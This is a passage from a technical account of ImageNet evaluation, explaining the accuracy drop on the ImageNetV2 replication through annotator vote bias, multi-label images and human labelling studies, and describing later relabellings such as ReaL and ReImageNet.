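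Test accuracy can change with the way images are selected, even if every label is correct. Suppose ten annotators look at two photographs of foxhounds. All ten select the first, but only six select the second, in which the dog is partly hidden. Both can be correct examples of the class, and the finished dataset labels both "English foxhound". The label doesn't preserve the information in the votes about how clearly each image fits the class. A stricter vote threshold excludes more images like the second, and the same models score higher.

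Model accuracy varied widely with selection frequency. In MatchedFrequency, models were about 20 points less accurate on images with selection frequencies between 0.4 and 0.6 than on the set as a whole. In the original validation set, the gap was 10 to 15 points. Recht and colleagues point out that they could have built an even harder test set from correct images that, on average, more than half of the annotators had accepted.

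Their review did not remove every wrong label. Guo scores MatchedFrequency against a later human relabelling and finds 11.9 per cent of its labels wrong. Volkov and colleagues, who used agreement between two strong models instead of human judgement, estimate that at least 436 of the set's 10,000 images have wrong labels. Errors on this scale affect a model's absolute score, but they do not explain the drop well. Using a similar human method, Guo reports that 15.7 per cent of the original validation labels are wrong, so the replication's labels appear to be no worse than the originals.

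### Image difficulty and model skill

The straight line that fits the convolutional networks does not fit much weaker models. Recht and colleagues also tested an older technique called Fisher vectors. The weakest version scored 21.2 per cent on the old images and 15.0 per cent on the new ones, where the line predicts 3.3 per cent.

A line fits all 67 models once their accuracies are converted to the probit scale. This scale replaces a percentage with the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 97.7 per cent becomes about 2. A gain of one percentage point is therefore a larger step on the probit scale when accuracy is already high.

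The team proposed a simple model to show how such a line could arise, in which every image has a difficulty t and every classifier has a skill s. The probability that the classifier gets the image right is Φ(s − t), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. When skill equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 per cent. The difficulties of the images in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ².

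One can think of the element of chance as random noise, z, added to an image's difficulty, so that the classifier succeeds whenever s is greater than t + z. The noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum t + z therefore follows a bell curve too, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Accuracy on the whole test set is the probability that this sum falls below s:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

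The probit scale undoes Φ and leaves (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which rises in a straight line with skill. This holds for both test sets, each with its own μ and σ. Since the classifier has the same skill on both, one can eliminate s and get a straight line between the two scores:

probit of new accuracy = u × probit of old accuracy + v

u = √(σ²(old) + 1) / √(σ²(new) + 1)

v = (μ(old) − μ(new)) / √(σ²(new) + 1)

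The slope u depends on how widely the difficulties vary in each set, and v depends mainly on how much harder the new images are on average. As an example, let σ² be 3 in both sets, and let the mean difficulty rise from 0 to 0.7. Then u is 1 and v is −0.35, so every classifier moves down by the same distance on the probit scale:

| Skill | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
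| 0.2 | 54.0 | 40.1 | 13.9 |
| 1.6 | 78.8 | 67.4 | 11.4 |
| 3.2 | 94.5 | 89.4 | 5.1 |

The middle row is close to ResNet-152's real scores. The order of the classifiers stays the same, and the better ones lose fewer percentage points, although the increase in difficulty is the same for all of them and none has overfitted.

The example also weakens the reading of the 1.11 slope as a sign that better models cope better with change. Better models can lose fewer percentage points simply because a fixed probit distance covers fewer points near the top of the scale. Between AlexNet and PNASNet-large, accuracy on the probit scale rises by about 0.79 for the old images and 0.74 for the new ones, which gives a slope slightly below 1. Heavy overfitting would still have made the new scores level off while the old ones kept rising. The new scores kept rising too, and this is stronger evidence against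 heavy overfitting than the slope above 1 in percentages.

Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, and other assumptions also lead to straight lines. The team's earlier paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), treats each test set as a mixture of easy and hard images in different proportions. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) proves a nearly straight probit relation for simple classifiers when the data shift in a random direction unrelated to their training. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that models agree with one another more often than their accuracies would imply, and show that a linear trend must then appear unless the shift is large. A good linear fit therefore cannot show what made the new images harder.

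### The conjecture about annotators

The team looked for simpler causes and found none large enough to explain the drop. Most of these checks used CIFAR-10, where retraining takes little compute. Adjusting one network's settings to suit the new images raised its accuracy only from 85.3 to 85.8 per cent. Adding about 1,000 of the new images to its training data also changed accuracy by less than a point. About 8 per cent of the original test images were near-copies of training images, but this could account for at most one point of the drop. A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right 53.1 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

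People did not find the new CIFAR-10 images harder either. Nine graduate students labelled the images from both test sets that models most often got wrong, without knowing which set each image came from, and were on average 0.8 percentage points more accurate on the new ones. Recht and colleagues call this experiment preliminary, and it doesn't show whether the same is true of ImageNet, where people without training struggle with many of the classes.

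Matching selection frequency did not make the new ImageNet images fully comparable to the originals. MatchedFrequency has a slightly higher mean selection frequency than the original set, 0.73 against 0.71, so it should have been slightly easier if selection frequency captured everything that affects difficulty. But even within the same band of selection frequency, models were less accurate on the new images, by about 20 points in the middle bands and by 5 to 10 points in the lowest and highest. Explanations for this differ. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) argues that more of the new images have several correct labels.

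Recht and colleagues conjecture that small variations in human annotation caused the drop. The three versions of ImageNetV2 make this plausible because accuracy depends strongly on how annotators' votes are used to select images. They do not test the conjecture directly, because the researchers changed the selection rule but kept the annotators and the task the same. The conjecture concerns differences the researchers could not avoid in 2018, such as different workers in different places, slightly different task pages and different pay. These differences could matter when classes are unclear. The "projectile" class, whose full name is "projectile, missile", covers thrown weapons that do not propel themselves, while "missile" means a rocket carrying a warhead. Two groups of conscientious annotators could interpret this distinction differently and so select different photographs for the test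 set.

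## Why accuracy fell on the new ImageNet test set

Recht and colleagues suspected that their annotators had judged photographs a little differently from ImageNet's. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a problem that would arise even if both groups had judged identically. Recht and colleagues chose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones, but they estimated each frequency from only about ten votes. Chance therefore had a large effect on the estimates, and choosing images by their votes favoured those whose votes happened to overstate their true frequency.

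### Matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom and colleagues explain the problem with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A always lands heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone wants to pick coins from B that behave like those in A, so they flip every coin ten times and keep the B coins that land heads each time. About one fair coin in 1,024 will do this. The chosen coins match pile A perfectly on those ten flips, but if the person flips each one ten more times, the coins will average five heads because they are still fair. The first ten flips could not have shown this, since the person chose the coins for their perfect record.

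The votes on an image vary by chance, as coin flips do. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible annotators who would select it. If that share is 75 per cent, ten annotators might give the image six votes or nine. The measured frequency is right on average for any one image, but not for images that someone picked because of their votes.

The candidates came straight from Flickr searches, and many were poor examples of their class. A candidate with eight votes out of ten is therefore more likely to be a mediocre image whose score was too high by chance than an excellent one whose score was too low. The original images had already passed ImageNet's vote, so excellent images were common among them, and an original with eight votes was probably scored too low. If researchers match a candidate with an original by votes, the candidate's true frequency will therefore tend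 to be lower.

The team calculated the size of this effect for a simple case, using beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a / (a + b). Suppose the candidates' true frequencies follow Beta(a, b), the originals' follow Beta(a + 1, b), and n annotators vote on each image. The new test set is then a blend of the two:

new set = n / (n + a + b) × originals + (a + b) / (n + a + b) × candidates

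If a and b are both 2, the originals follow Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.600, and the candidates follow Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.500. With ten annotators, the new set is 10/14 original and 4/14 candidate, so its mean is 0.571. With 40 annotators, its mean is 0.591. The mean gets closer to 0.600 as the number of annotators grows but never reaches it.

The blend results from the rule for accepting images. To make the candidates resemble the originals, one has to favour images with frequencies that are more common among the originals. In this example, an image with true frequency s should get a weight of 2s. The researchers see only its number of votes, k, and the corresponding weight is 2(k + 2) / 14 for ten annotators. Averaged over the luck of the votes, the weights are:

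| True selection frequency | Weight if frequencies were exact | Weight with 40 annotators | Weight with 10 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.43 |

With exact frequencies, a clear image (0.8) would be four times as likely to enter the new set as an unclear one (0.2). With ten annotators, it is only two and a half times as likely. The real frequencies don't follow such neat curves, so the formula shows the direction of the error, but measuring its size would require new votes.

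### New votes and old votes

Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 annotators per image for part of the original validation set and all of MatchedFrequency, the version of the new test set that was meant to copy the original. Each grid of 48 images mixed ten old images, ten new ones, 22 other Flickr candidates and six controls. The old images had an average selection frequency of 85.2 per cent and the new ones 80.7 per cent. In the replication's own votes, the new images had averaged two points higher than the old ones. But the replication had used those same votes to choose the new images, which favoured images that scored high by chance and made their average too high.

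Both averages rose a lot between the two studies, which suggests that the conditions had changed. Engstrom and colleagues paid workers about twice as much, admitted only those with a good record, shuffled the images for each worker, and put more good images in each grid. They argue that these changes should not favour old images over new ones, because workers could not tell them apart. That is reasonable, but the team also checked the replication's original votes, where the conditions were the same for both sets.

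They tested this theory in three ways. First, they repeated the matching with fewer annotators, and the accuracy gap grew as predicted, from 12 points with ten annotators to 14 with five. Second, they chose images using five votes each and held back the rest. The chosen images averaged 0.71 on the votes used to choose them but 0.69 on the held-back votes, while the old images averaged 0.71 on both. Finally, they used some of the held-back votes to remove the poorest candidates before matching. This would make no difference if matching worked perfectly, but models scored about three points higher on the set from the cleaned pool, even though the two sets had almost identical measured selection frequencies.

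These checks establish that the bias was present in the original replication. Its size is less certain, because the new images were only two points behind in the held-back votes, compared with four and a half in the new survey. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the average is a poor guide to the effect on accuracy. If half of the workers had ignored the task and selected nothing, the difference between the averages would halve, but the images would be just as hard for models.

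### What remains after correction

To see how much of the accuracy drop came from this mismatch, the team estimated how models would have scored if the new images had had the same distribution of true selection frequencies as the old ones. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of clear images right and 50 per cent of unclear ones. If half the new images are clear, the model scores 65 per cent on the new set. If 70 per cent of the old images are clear, reweighting the new set to match raises the score to 71 per cent, so the mismatch accounts for six percentage points of the drop.

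Since nobody can observe true frequencies, the team made this correction in three ways, each with its own assumption:

| Method | Average gap left, in points | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 | The original matching worked |
| Reweighting by the new votes | 5.7 | Forty votes give the true frequency |
| Jackknife | 4.6 | The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n |
| Parametric model | 3.6 ± 1.5 | True frequencies and accuracy follow smooth curves of a chosen kind |

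Simple reweighting treats the result of 40 votes per image as exact. This repeats the replication's mistake on a smaller scale, so it probably corrects too little. With only ten of the new votes per image, simple reweighting would have left a gap of 7.3 points.

The jackknife is a standard statistical method that estimates the remaining error by leaving out one annotator at a time. If the error with n annotators is c/n, going from 40 annotators to 39 changes it by c/39 − c/40. Multiplying this change by 39 gives c/40, the entire error at 40 annotators. In the data, the corrected accuracy rose slightly faster with more annotators than this assumption allows, so the jackknife probably corrects too little as well.

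The parametric model describes the true frequencies in each set as a mixture of three beta distributions and treats the votes on an image as independent. It then fits a smooth curve linking true frequency to accuracy that would produce the observed results. It is the most complete of the three methods but depends most on its assumptions. The estimates were stable when the team varied the number of curves and annotators, which is reassuring but can't show that this kind of curve is right.

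*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which relabelled the original validation images, attributes the drop to this bias. That is a slight overstatement, since Engstrom and colleagues leave 3.6 points unexplained. Their correction also lowers the slope of new scores against old ones from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Later models therefore appear to gain about as much on new images as on old ones, rather than more. This is still evidence against heavy overfitting, but it is weaker than before the correction.

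Other biases in the votes may explain some of the remaining gap. Some annotators select images more readily than others, regardless of what the images show, and the parametric model does not account for this. Engstrom and colleagues think accounting for it would probably explain more of the drop.

The original images also had to satisfy both ImageNet's annotators and the replication's, whereas the new images had to satisfy only the replication's. Suppose ImageNet's annotators accepted only projectiles in flight, while the replication's also accepted projectiles on display in a museum. An original image with many votes in the replication would meet both standards, but a new image with as many votes might meet only the looser one. Recht and colleagues had conjectured something close to this. It is hard to test now because the ImageNet team did not record enough about how its annotators decided.

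### Images with several correct labels

A low selection frequency does little to explain why a model has trouble with an image. Anzaku and colleagues propose that many of the models' supposed mistakes on the new images are correct answers that the scoring counts as wrong. By their count, about 48 per cent of the new images have more than one correct label, compared with about 16 per cent of the originals.

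To measure what models recognise in such images, they take a variable number of guesses. If an image has k correct labels, they take the model's k most likely classes, so a photograph of a desk, a laptop and a mouse allows three guesses. They score these guesses with a measure called ASMA, for average subgroup multi-label accuracy. It first calculates accuracy separately for images with one label, two labels and so on, then averages the groups with equal weight. They compare this with ordinary top-1 accuracy and with "ReaL" accuracy, which accepts a model's first guess if it matches any correct label. For 315 models, the drops from the old set to the new one were:

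| Measure | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | about 6 to 14 |
| ReaL accuracy | 0 to 11 |
| ASMA | 0 to 6 |

When scored by ReaL accuracy, 78 of the 315 models had a gap of less than one point. Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the reported drop comes largely from single-label scoring.

However, a more lenient measure will usually shrink a gap whatever caused it. Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of old images and 32 per cent of new ones wrong, a gap of 12 points. If a new measure counts half of the errors in each set as correct, the error rates fall to 10 and 16 per cent and the gap halves to six points. Recht and colleagues had already seen this with top-5 accuracy, where the average drop was 8.2 points instead of 11.8. To show that extra labels explain the gap, one would have to find that accepting them removes a larger share of errors on the new images than on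 the old ones, and that this isn't because more labels per image count as correct in the new set.

The new images have a more generous set of correct labels than the original ones. Their labels come from an earlier project, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024), in which a strong model proposed 20 classes for each image and two annotators chose among them. If the annotators disagreed, or if either left out the official label, a more experienced annotator revised the result, which happened for 6,425 of the 10,000 images. The labels for the original images come from *Are we done with ImageNet?*, whose annotators saw only eight proposals per image. Annotators are likely to accept more labels when they choose from 20 than when they choose from eight.

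The share of original images found to contain several labelled objects seems to depend heavily on the procedure. Guo, using the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, puts it at 30 per cent or more, nearly twice the 16 per cent in the comparison with the new set. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) applied one procedure to both sets in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Anzaku and colleagues report that it gave 30.0 per cent for the old images and 34.4 per cent for the new ones, from samples of 1,000 each. With samples this size, the true difference could be close to zero or as large as eight points.

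Tsipras and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy was at least ten points lower on images with several objects. If the gap is ten points, increasing the share of these images by 32 percentage points would lower a model's score by about 3.2 points, but increasing it by 4.4 percentage points would lower the score by only about 0.4. Even with a gap of 20 points, the smaller increase would explain less than one point of the drop.

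ASMA should correct for different numbers of labels, because it compares groups of images with the same number. But it also weights these groups equally, which changes what the test measures. In the original set, 84 per cent of the images with accepted labels have just one, but this group counts the same as the much smaller groups with four or five. The published formula counts every one of the 1,000 classes on which the guesses and the answer key agree, including the hundreds that appear in neither, so nearly every score would be above 98 per cent. But the best score that Anzaku and colleagues report on a test of artificial collages is 74.5 per cent, so they must have calculated it differently, perhaps from the overlap between the guessed and correct labels.

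In their more detailed results, models usually recovered fewer of the labels in the new set, even among images with the same number of labels, so the number of labels explains only part of the drop. Anzaku and colleagues accept this when they discuss the results, but they conclude that models do equally well or even better on the new set. The scores in the table do not support that conclusion.

### People who labelled both sets

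Shankar and colleagues, a team of six that included all four researchers from the replication, tested whether people also found the new images harder. Untrained people do badly with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so five of the researchers spent months learning them. They practised on original validation images that were not in the test, consulted a dog-show judge about difficult breeds and wrote a 400-page labelling guide.

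The test mixed 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in random order. Each of the five labellers labelled all of them over 28 days, taking a median of 26 seconds per image. They could refer to the guide and to 100 training images per class. An answer counted as correct if it matched any label that reviewers had accepted for the image. To decide which labels to accept, three of the five had earlier judged every prediction from 72 models. After the test, all five also reviewed the human answers, which were mixed with model predictions so that the reviewers would not favour their own.

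| Participant | Old images, per cent correct | New images, per cent correct | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

Every model tested lost roughly five to eight points on the new test set, while each person lost less than one. The best model, FixRes, had also trained on a billion Instagram images. FixRes and person D were almost equally accurate on the old images, but FixRes lost 5.9 points on the new ones and person D lost 0.9. People therefore can't have lost less only because their scores were already near the maximum.

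In the fairest available test of whether multi-label images explain the drop in accuracy, the same reviewers accepted several labels for both sets. Accepting every correct label raised the models' scores, by a median of 8.9 points on the original images, but most of the drop remained.

The human result has weaknesses. Persons A, B and C had seen the test images and their labels during the earlier review. They waited six months before training began, and D and E, who had never seen the images, had equally small drops, but two people are a small comparison group. All five were also co-authors of the study and helped decide which answers were correct, so if they all confused two similar species, the wrong answer could have been counted as right. This is less of a concern for the 590 object classes, where the people scored between 96.7 and 99.8 per cent on the new images and FixRes scored 89.1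 per cent.

With 1,000 images per set, one person's drop is uncertain by about two points either way. Four of the five did slightly worse on the new images, so the new images may be a little harder for people too. The median labelling time was a minute or less for 756 of the old images but only 714 of the new ones, a difference that chance would seldom produce and another hint that the new images are harder. Anzaku and colleagues point out that it is unclear which version of the new test set the study's 1,000 images came from. If some came from the two easier versions, the models' drop on MatchedFrequency would be larger than the table shows.

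### How the explanations fit together

The matching bias and the human result are compatible, although the drop seems to be due to the test set in one case and the models in the other. Engstrom and colleagues explain why the new set contains more images that crowd workers often don't select. Models were less accurate on such images in the old set too, so a test with more of them produces lower scores. Trained people with a guide and plenty of time can usually identify these images, so including more of them hardly affects human scores. On this account, the models' weakness is real but was already present on the old test set, and the replication accidentally exposed more of it.

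Mistakes on harder images do not fully explain the drop either. Guo found that, according to the labels that Anzaku's team collected, the official label is wrong for 67 per cent of the new images that all of 66 models get wrong, compared with 61 per cent of such images in the original validation set. But wrong labels are common among these images in both sets, and they cannot explain the drop in the study by Shankar and colleagues, where reviewers had checked the labels. Of the 2,000 images in that test, 27 were misclassified by all 72 models and ten by all five people. Only two images, both of dogs, were in both groups.

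Images with more than one correct label probably explain a small part of the drop, which overlaps with the part explained by the matching bias. One ImageNet photograph has the official label "picket fence", but the fence is behind a wedding party, and "groom", "suit" and "gown" are also correct. Crowd workers looking for picket fences might well not select it, and a model might predict "gown". If the new set has more images like this, adding the percentage points attributed to each explanation would count the same mistakes twice.

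About three or four points of the original drop, give or take 1.5, remain after the best correction for matching. Differences between annotators and the looser standard for new images could each explain some of this. A little overfitting may also contribute, since Engstrom and colleagues could not separate it from a difference between the images. None of the three studies combines the correction for matching with scoring that accepts several labels, so it is unknown how much of the drop would remain after both.

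It is also still unclear why models are less accurate on images that annotators selected less often. Recht and colleagues suggested small objects, unusual poses and photographic filters such as sepia, but did not test these explanations. A fair test would have to compare old and new images that a new group of annotators had selected equally often, with enough votes on each image to keep chance from distorting the matching again.

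## Labelling the same ImageNet images again

The replication used new photographs as well as new annotators. Other teams relabelled ImageNet's original 50,000 validation photographs, so any change in the labels must come from the people, their tools or the question they were asked.

ImageNet's makers accidentally labelled some images twice. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found that 797 of the validation images have pixel-identical copies in the training set, each with a different label. The makers had removed duplicates within a class but not between classes, so a photograph that turned up in two searches could enter the dataset with two labels. Often both labels were right. The researchers had a list of every label that reviewers had accepted for 331 of these images, and the training label was on the list for 219 of them.

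### Letting models propose the labels

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), researchers at Google Brain and DeepMind relabelled the validation set. They wanted raters to compare several class names instead of judging one in isolation. They used models to select the names, as Tsipras and colleagues did the same year.

Nineteen models each proposed their top-scoring label for an image and any other label they scored unusually highly. With the original label added, each image had an average of 13 proposals. To shorten the list, the researchers had five computer-vision experts label 256 images, then looked for the group of models that made the fewest wrong proposals while still covering 97 per cent of the experts' labels. They settled on a group of six, which reduced the average to 7.4 proposals per image.

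When all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without asking anyone. That left 24,889 images, about half of the set, for people to check. Five crowd workers judged each proposed label, seeing up to eight at once. They answered "yes" or "no" if they were 95 per cent sure, and "maybe" otherwise. The researchers combined the answers with the Dawid-Skene model, which came closer to the experts' labels than majority vote. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth answer, because it could reflect knowledge from an expert website.

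The result, known as ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images had no label, and the researchers left them out of the scoring. ReaL accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches any of an image's labels. On this measure, the original labels score 90.0 per cent, and two models, BiT-L and Noisy Student, score about 90.5. BiT-L was one of the models used to propose the ReaL labels, which may have favoured it, but Noisy Student was not.

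The researchers then compared progress on the two sets of labels. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 of a point on ReaL among the less accurate half of their models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Some flattening is expected because good models have less room to improve on an easier test, so the share of errors removed is a fairer comparison. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, errors fell by 45 per cent on the original labels and 54 per cent on ReaL. From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, they fell by 51 per cent on the original labels but only 45 per cent on ReaL. Some of the later progress therefore seems to have been specific to predicting the original labels, although mistakes in ReaL could also have limited the best models' scores.

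### The "desktop computer" class

To see how models predict the original label so well, the researchers looked at classes that often appear together. Among the images labelled "desktop computer", 87 per cent also show a monitor and 78 per cent a keyboard, both of which are ImageNet classes. If an image has four correct labels, a guesser who knows them all and picks one at random will match the original label a quarter of the time. Averaged over the "desktop computer" images, such a guesser would score 29.9 per cent. Noisy Student and another strong model each scored 71.1 per cent. Even VGG-16, an early and much weaker network, scored 60.0 per cent.

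If ImageNet's makers had picked the original label at random from the correct ones, the picture would have contained no clue to their choice, and nobody could have beaten the guesser by a wide margin, however well they recognised objects. The models did much better, so there must be such clues, and the models must have learned them from the training images. Photographs found by searching for "desktop computer" probably differ from those found with "monitor" in their framing or in what else is on the desk. A model that picks up such differences has learned how ImageNet's makers labelled images, as the models that predicted "pickelhaube" had, but has not become any better at recognising objects.

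The researchers found the same pattern across 253 classes that often overlap with others, and concluded that a significant part of recent progress had come from exploiting the labelling procedure. That slightly overstates the case, because the guesser gives all correct labels equal weight. For "convertible", the guesser scores 73.0 per cent and Noisy Student 97.6, but the competing label is often "car wheel", and most people would also choose "convertible" for a photograph of one. Some of the models' advantage over the guesser therefore comes from reasonably choosing the label for the main object. This may also be true of "desktop computer", since the monitor and keyboard are parts of it.

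### Checking only the suspicious labels

Relabelling all 50,000 validation images is expensive, so some teams have checked only the labels that differ from a model's predictions. In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a ResNet-50 to flag 5,440 validation images. Five crowd workers saw each image with its original label and the model's alternative, and chose one label, both or neither. The team counted the original label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it alone, which happened for 2,916 images, or 5.8 per cent of the validation set.

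Correcting or removing these labels did not change the ranking of 34 models on the whole validation set. But on the 1,428 images for which most workers preferred the model's alternative, the order nearly reversed. NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if such images made up 9 per cent of the test set instead of 2.9 per cent, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50. They suspect that large models learn the systematic mistakes in the labels, so a noisy test set can lead people to choose the wrong model.

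The reversal is partly a result of how the team chose the images. ResNet-50's predictions contradicted the original label on all 1,428, and the corrected label is the one ResNet-50 predicted instead. Similar networks were therefore likely to do well on these images, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place. The team saw the same trend on CIFAR-10, but there too it had found the errors using a network from the tested family. Large models may well reproduce labelling mistakes more often, but images chosen this way will exaggerate the difference.

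The team also asked experts to review 1,934 images, including 1,000 that the model had not flagged. The experts at first agreed on only 77 per cent of them and settled the rest by discussion. They found errors in 16 per cent of the unflagged images, from which the team estimated that nearly 20 per cent of all validation labels are wrong. But in more than half of the errors in the unflagged images, the original label and another label were both right. If those count as correct, the experts' figures imply an error rate of roughly 9 per cent.

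Vasudevan and colleagues tested a stronger model against better labels. Shankar and colleagues had already recorded several acceptable labels for 20,000 validation images, and the model seemed to make 676 mistakes on these. A panel of five reviewed all of them and discussed any new prediction they disagreed about. In 298 of the supposed mistakes, or 44 per cent, they found that the prediction was correct or unclear, or that the original label was the problem. In one case, the model had predicted "taxi" for a yellow car with no other sign of being one. A panellist recognised a bridge in the background, worked out the city and found that its taxis were the same model of car with the same design of number plate. About 40 per cent of the remaining mistakes were major, meaning they would be obvious to anyone who knew the classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for pieces of dough.

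A list of accepted labels can become outdated when models improve. No earlier model had made 221 of the 676 predictions, so no reviewer had judged them, and 140 of these turned out to be correct or to expose a wrong label. On the replication's new test set, the panel reviewed 100 of the model's apparent mistakes and excused 47. The panel acknowledged that its method finds a wrong label only if some model's prediction differs from it, so reviewers will miss any mistake that all the models have learned from the training data. ReaL has the same limitation, because its raters never saw the images on which the models agreed with the original label.

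### ReImageNet

In August 2026 Volkov and colleagues, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, published ReImageNet, a relabelling in which people annotated every validation image from scratch. They recruited and trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50. None was a professional expert in the subjects of the images, but some were car or dog enthusiasts. Each annotator worked through groups of related classes, with a median of seven classes per group, instead of choosing from all 1,000 at once. Where possible, annotators were given subjects they knew.

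ReImageNet's annotators first looked through the pictures that already had a given label and then wrote a definition to fit them, whereas the original annotators had received a definition before looking at pictures. ReImageNet reversed the order because the official definitions were often misleading. ImageNet's "ear" class is supposed to mean an ear of grain, but nearly all its images show maize. "Tiger cat" includes striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. When a definition was in doubt, the annotators and researchers settled it in a group chat.

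The annotators drew a box around each object and could give it more than one label. The software suggested five boxes and displayed 20 possible classes from an image-recognition model, with example pictures for each. To check consistency, the researchers sometimes gave several annotators the same images without telling them.

The team expected earlier studies of ImageNet to help it write reliable instructions in advance, but new problems kept appearing and it revised the instructions repeatedly. The largest revision changed which objects to label. At first, annotators were told to label every visible object from an ImageNet class. If they zoomed in, they could find a minivan and a car wheel in a picture of a hot-air balloon, and a T-shirt and a sock in a picture of a fountain. Some of these objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and people recognised them from their surroundings rather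 than their appearance. Because the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked, the team changed the rule to labelling the objects that stand out at first sight, which it describes elsewhere as what someone notices within five seconds.

Annotators had also asked whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The team decided to label such objects normally and add a tag for "rendition" or "reflection", so that researchers can include or exclude them later. The class "triceratops" needs some such rule, because no photograph can show a living one.

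The results for the 50,000 images were:

| What the annotators found | Images | Share, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One class, the original label | 28,685 | 57.4 |
| One class, but not the original label | 2,763 | 5.5 |
| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6 |
| Several classes, without the original label | 1,387 | 2.8 |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8 |

The second, fourth and fifth rows add up to the team's figure of about 12 per cent wrong labels. A third of the images have several labels, but the original label is among them for 92 per cent of those images.

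With the new labels, some models improved much more than others. The team left out images without an ImageNet class and accepted any correct label:

| Model | Kind | Original labels | New labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0 | 77.0 | +6.1 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.5 | 74.9 | +5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5 | 77.6 | +5.1 |
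| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Trained to match images with text | 86.7 | 89.0 | +2.3 |
| DINOv3 | Compares images with labelled ImageNet examples | 86.5 | 87.7 | +1.2 |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.3 | 91.4 | +0.1 |

A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, gained five or six points. The supervised models, among which the team includes DINOv3, gained at most 1.2. Accepting several labels makes the test more lenient for every model, so leniency alone doesn't explain why the gains were so unequal. The team's explanation is that a model trained on ImageNet's labels has learned their mistakes. Once a wrong label is removed, such a model no longer gains points by repeating it.

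An earlier study by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It used new labels for images in 625 of the classes, which left out most wild animals. In 9.5 per cent of those images, annotators had found at least one ImageNet class but rejected the original label. The published scores imply that EVA-02 predicted the rejected label in about 60 per cent of these cases and Qwen3-VL in about 30 per cent. This is more direct evidence of learned labelling habits than the "desktop computer" result, because the models repeated a label that annotators considered false. However, it depends on the annotators having been right, and the study gives reasons to doubt that.

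### When GPT-4o and the annotators differed

Kisel and colleagues took 2,972 images for which their annotators had rejected the original label, and compared the new labels with those from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The two differed on about half of the images. Annotators then reviewed these images with four answers shown in random order: the new labels, GPT-4o's, the original label and SigLIP 2's prediction. The annotators did not know where each answer had come from.

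For images given one label in the first annotation, annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own in 52.6 per cent of the disputed cases. They kept their label without adding GPT-4o's in 30.9 per cent, and chose something else in the rest. By this second judgement, their first correction had been completely wrong in 50.6 per cent of cases. For images given several labels, they adopted or added GPT-4o's answer in 49.5 per cent of cases, but mostly by adding it to a list that was already partly right. Only 8.7 per cent of those first corrections were completely wrong.

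Half of the disputed single-label corrections were not upheld when checked again, even though they came from trained people who had already decided that ImageNet was wrong. The images were some of the hardest in the set, so ReImageNet's overall error rate should be much lower. The second check may also have been wrong, since no outside expert settled the disputes and choosing among four suggested answers is a different task from naming an object without help.

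Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and language models label better together than either does alone, and in the case study each did catch some of the other's mistakes. In ReImageNet's final check, still under way when they published, annotators therefore see suggestions from multimodal language models next to the finished definitions. This will probably catch more errors, but it also makes the labels less independent of the kind of model that gains most from them.

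The team acknowledges that even anonymous suggestions may nudge annotators. It also lists other limits. All seven annotators had a European background, from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece or Latvia, and had to look up unfamiliar things such as the abaya, a robe that many Muslim women wear. None were wildlife experts. The shared definitions keep labels consistent, but a wrong definition affects every image in its class. The new labels cover only the validation images, and the definitions, which the annotators wrote to fit those images, may not suit the training images. Annotators also still differ in which objects they notice.

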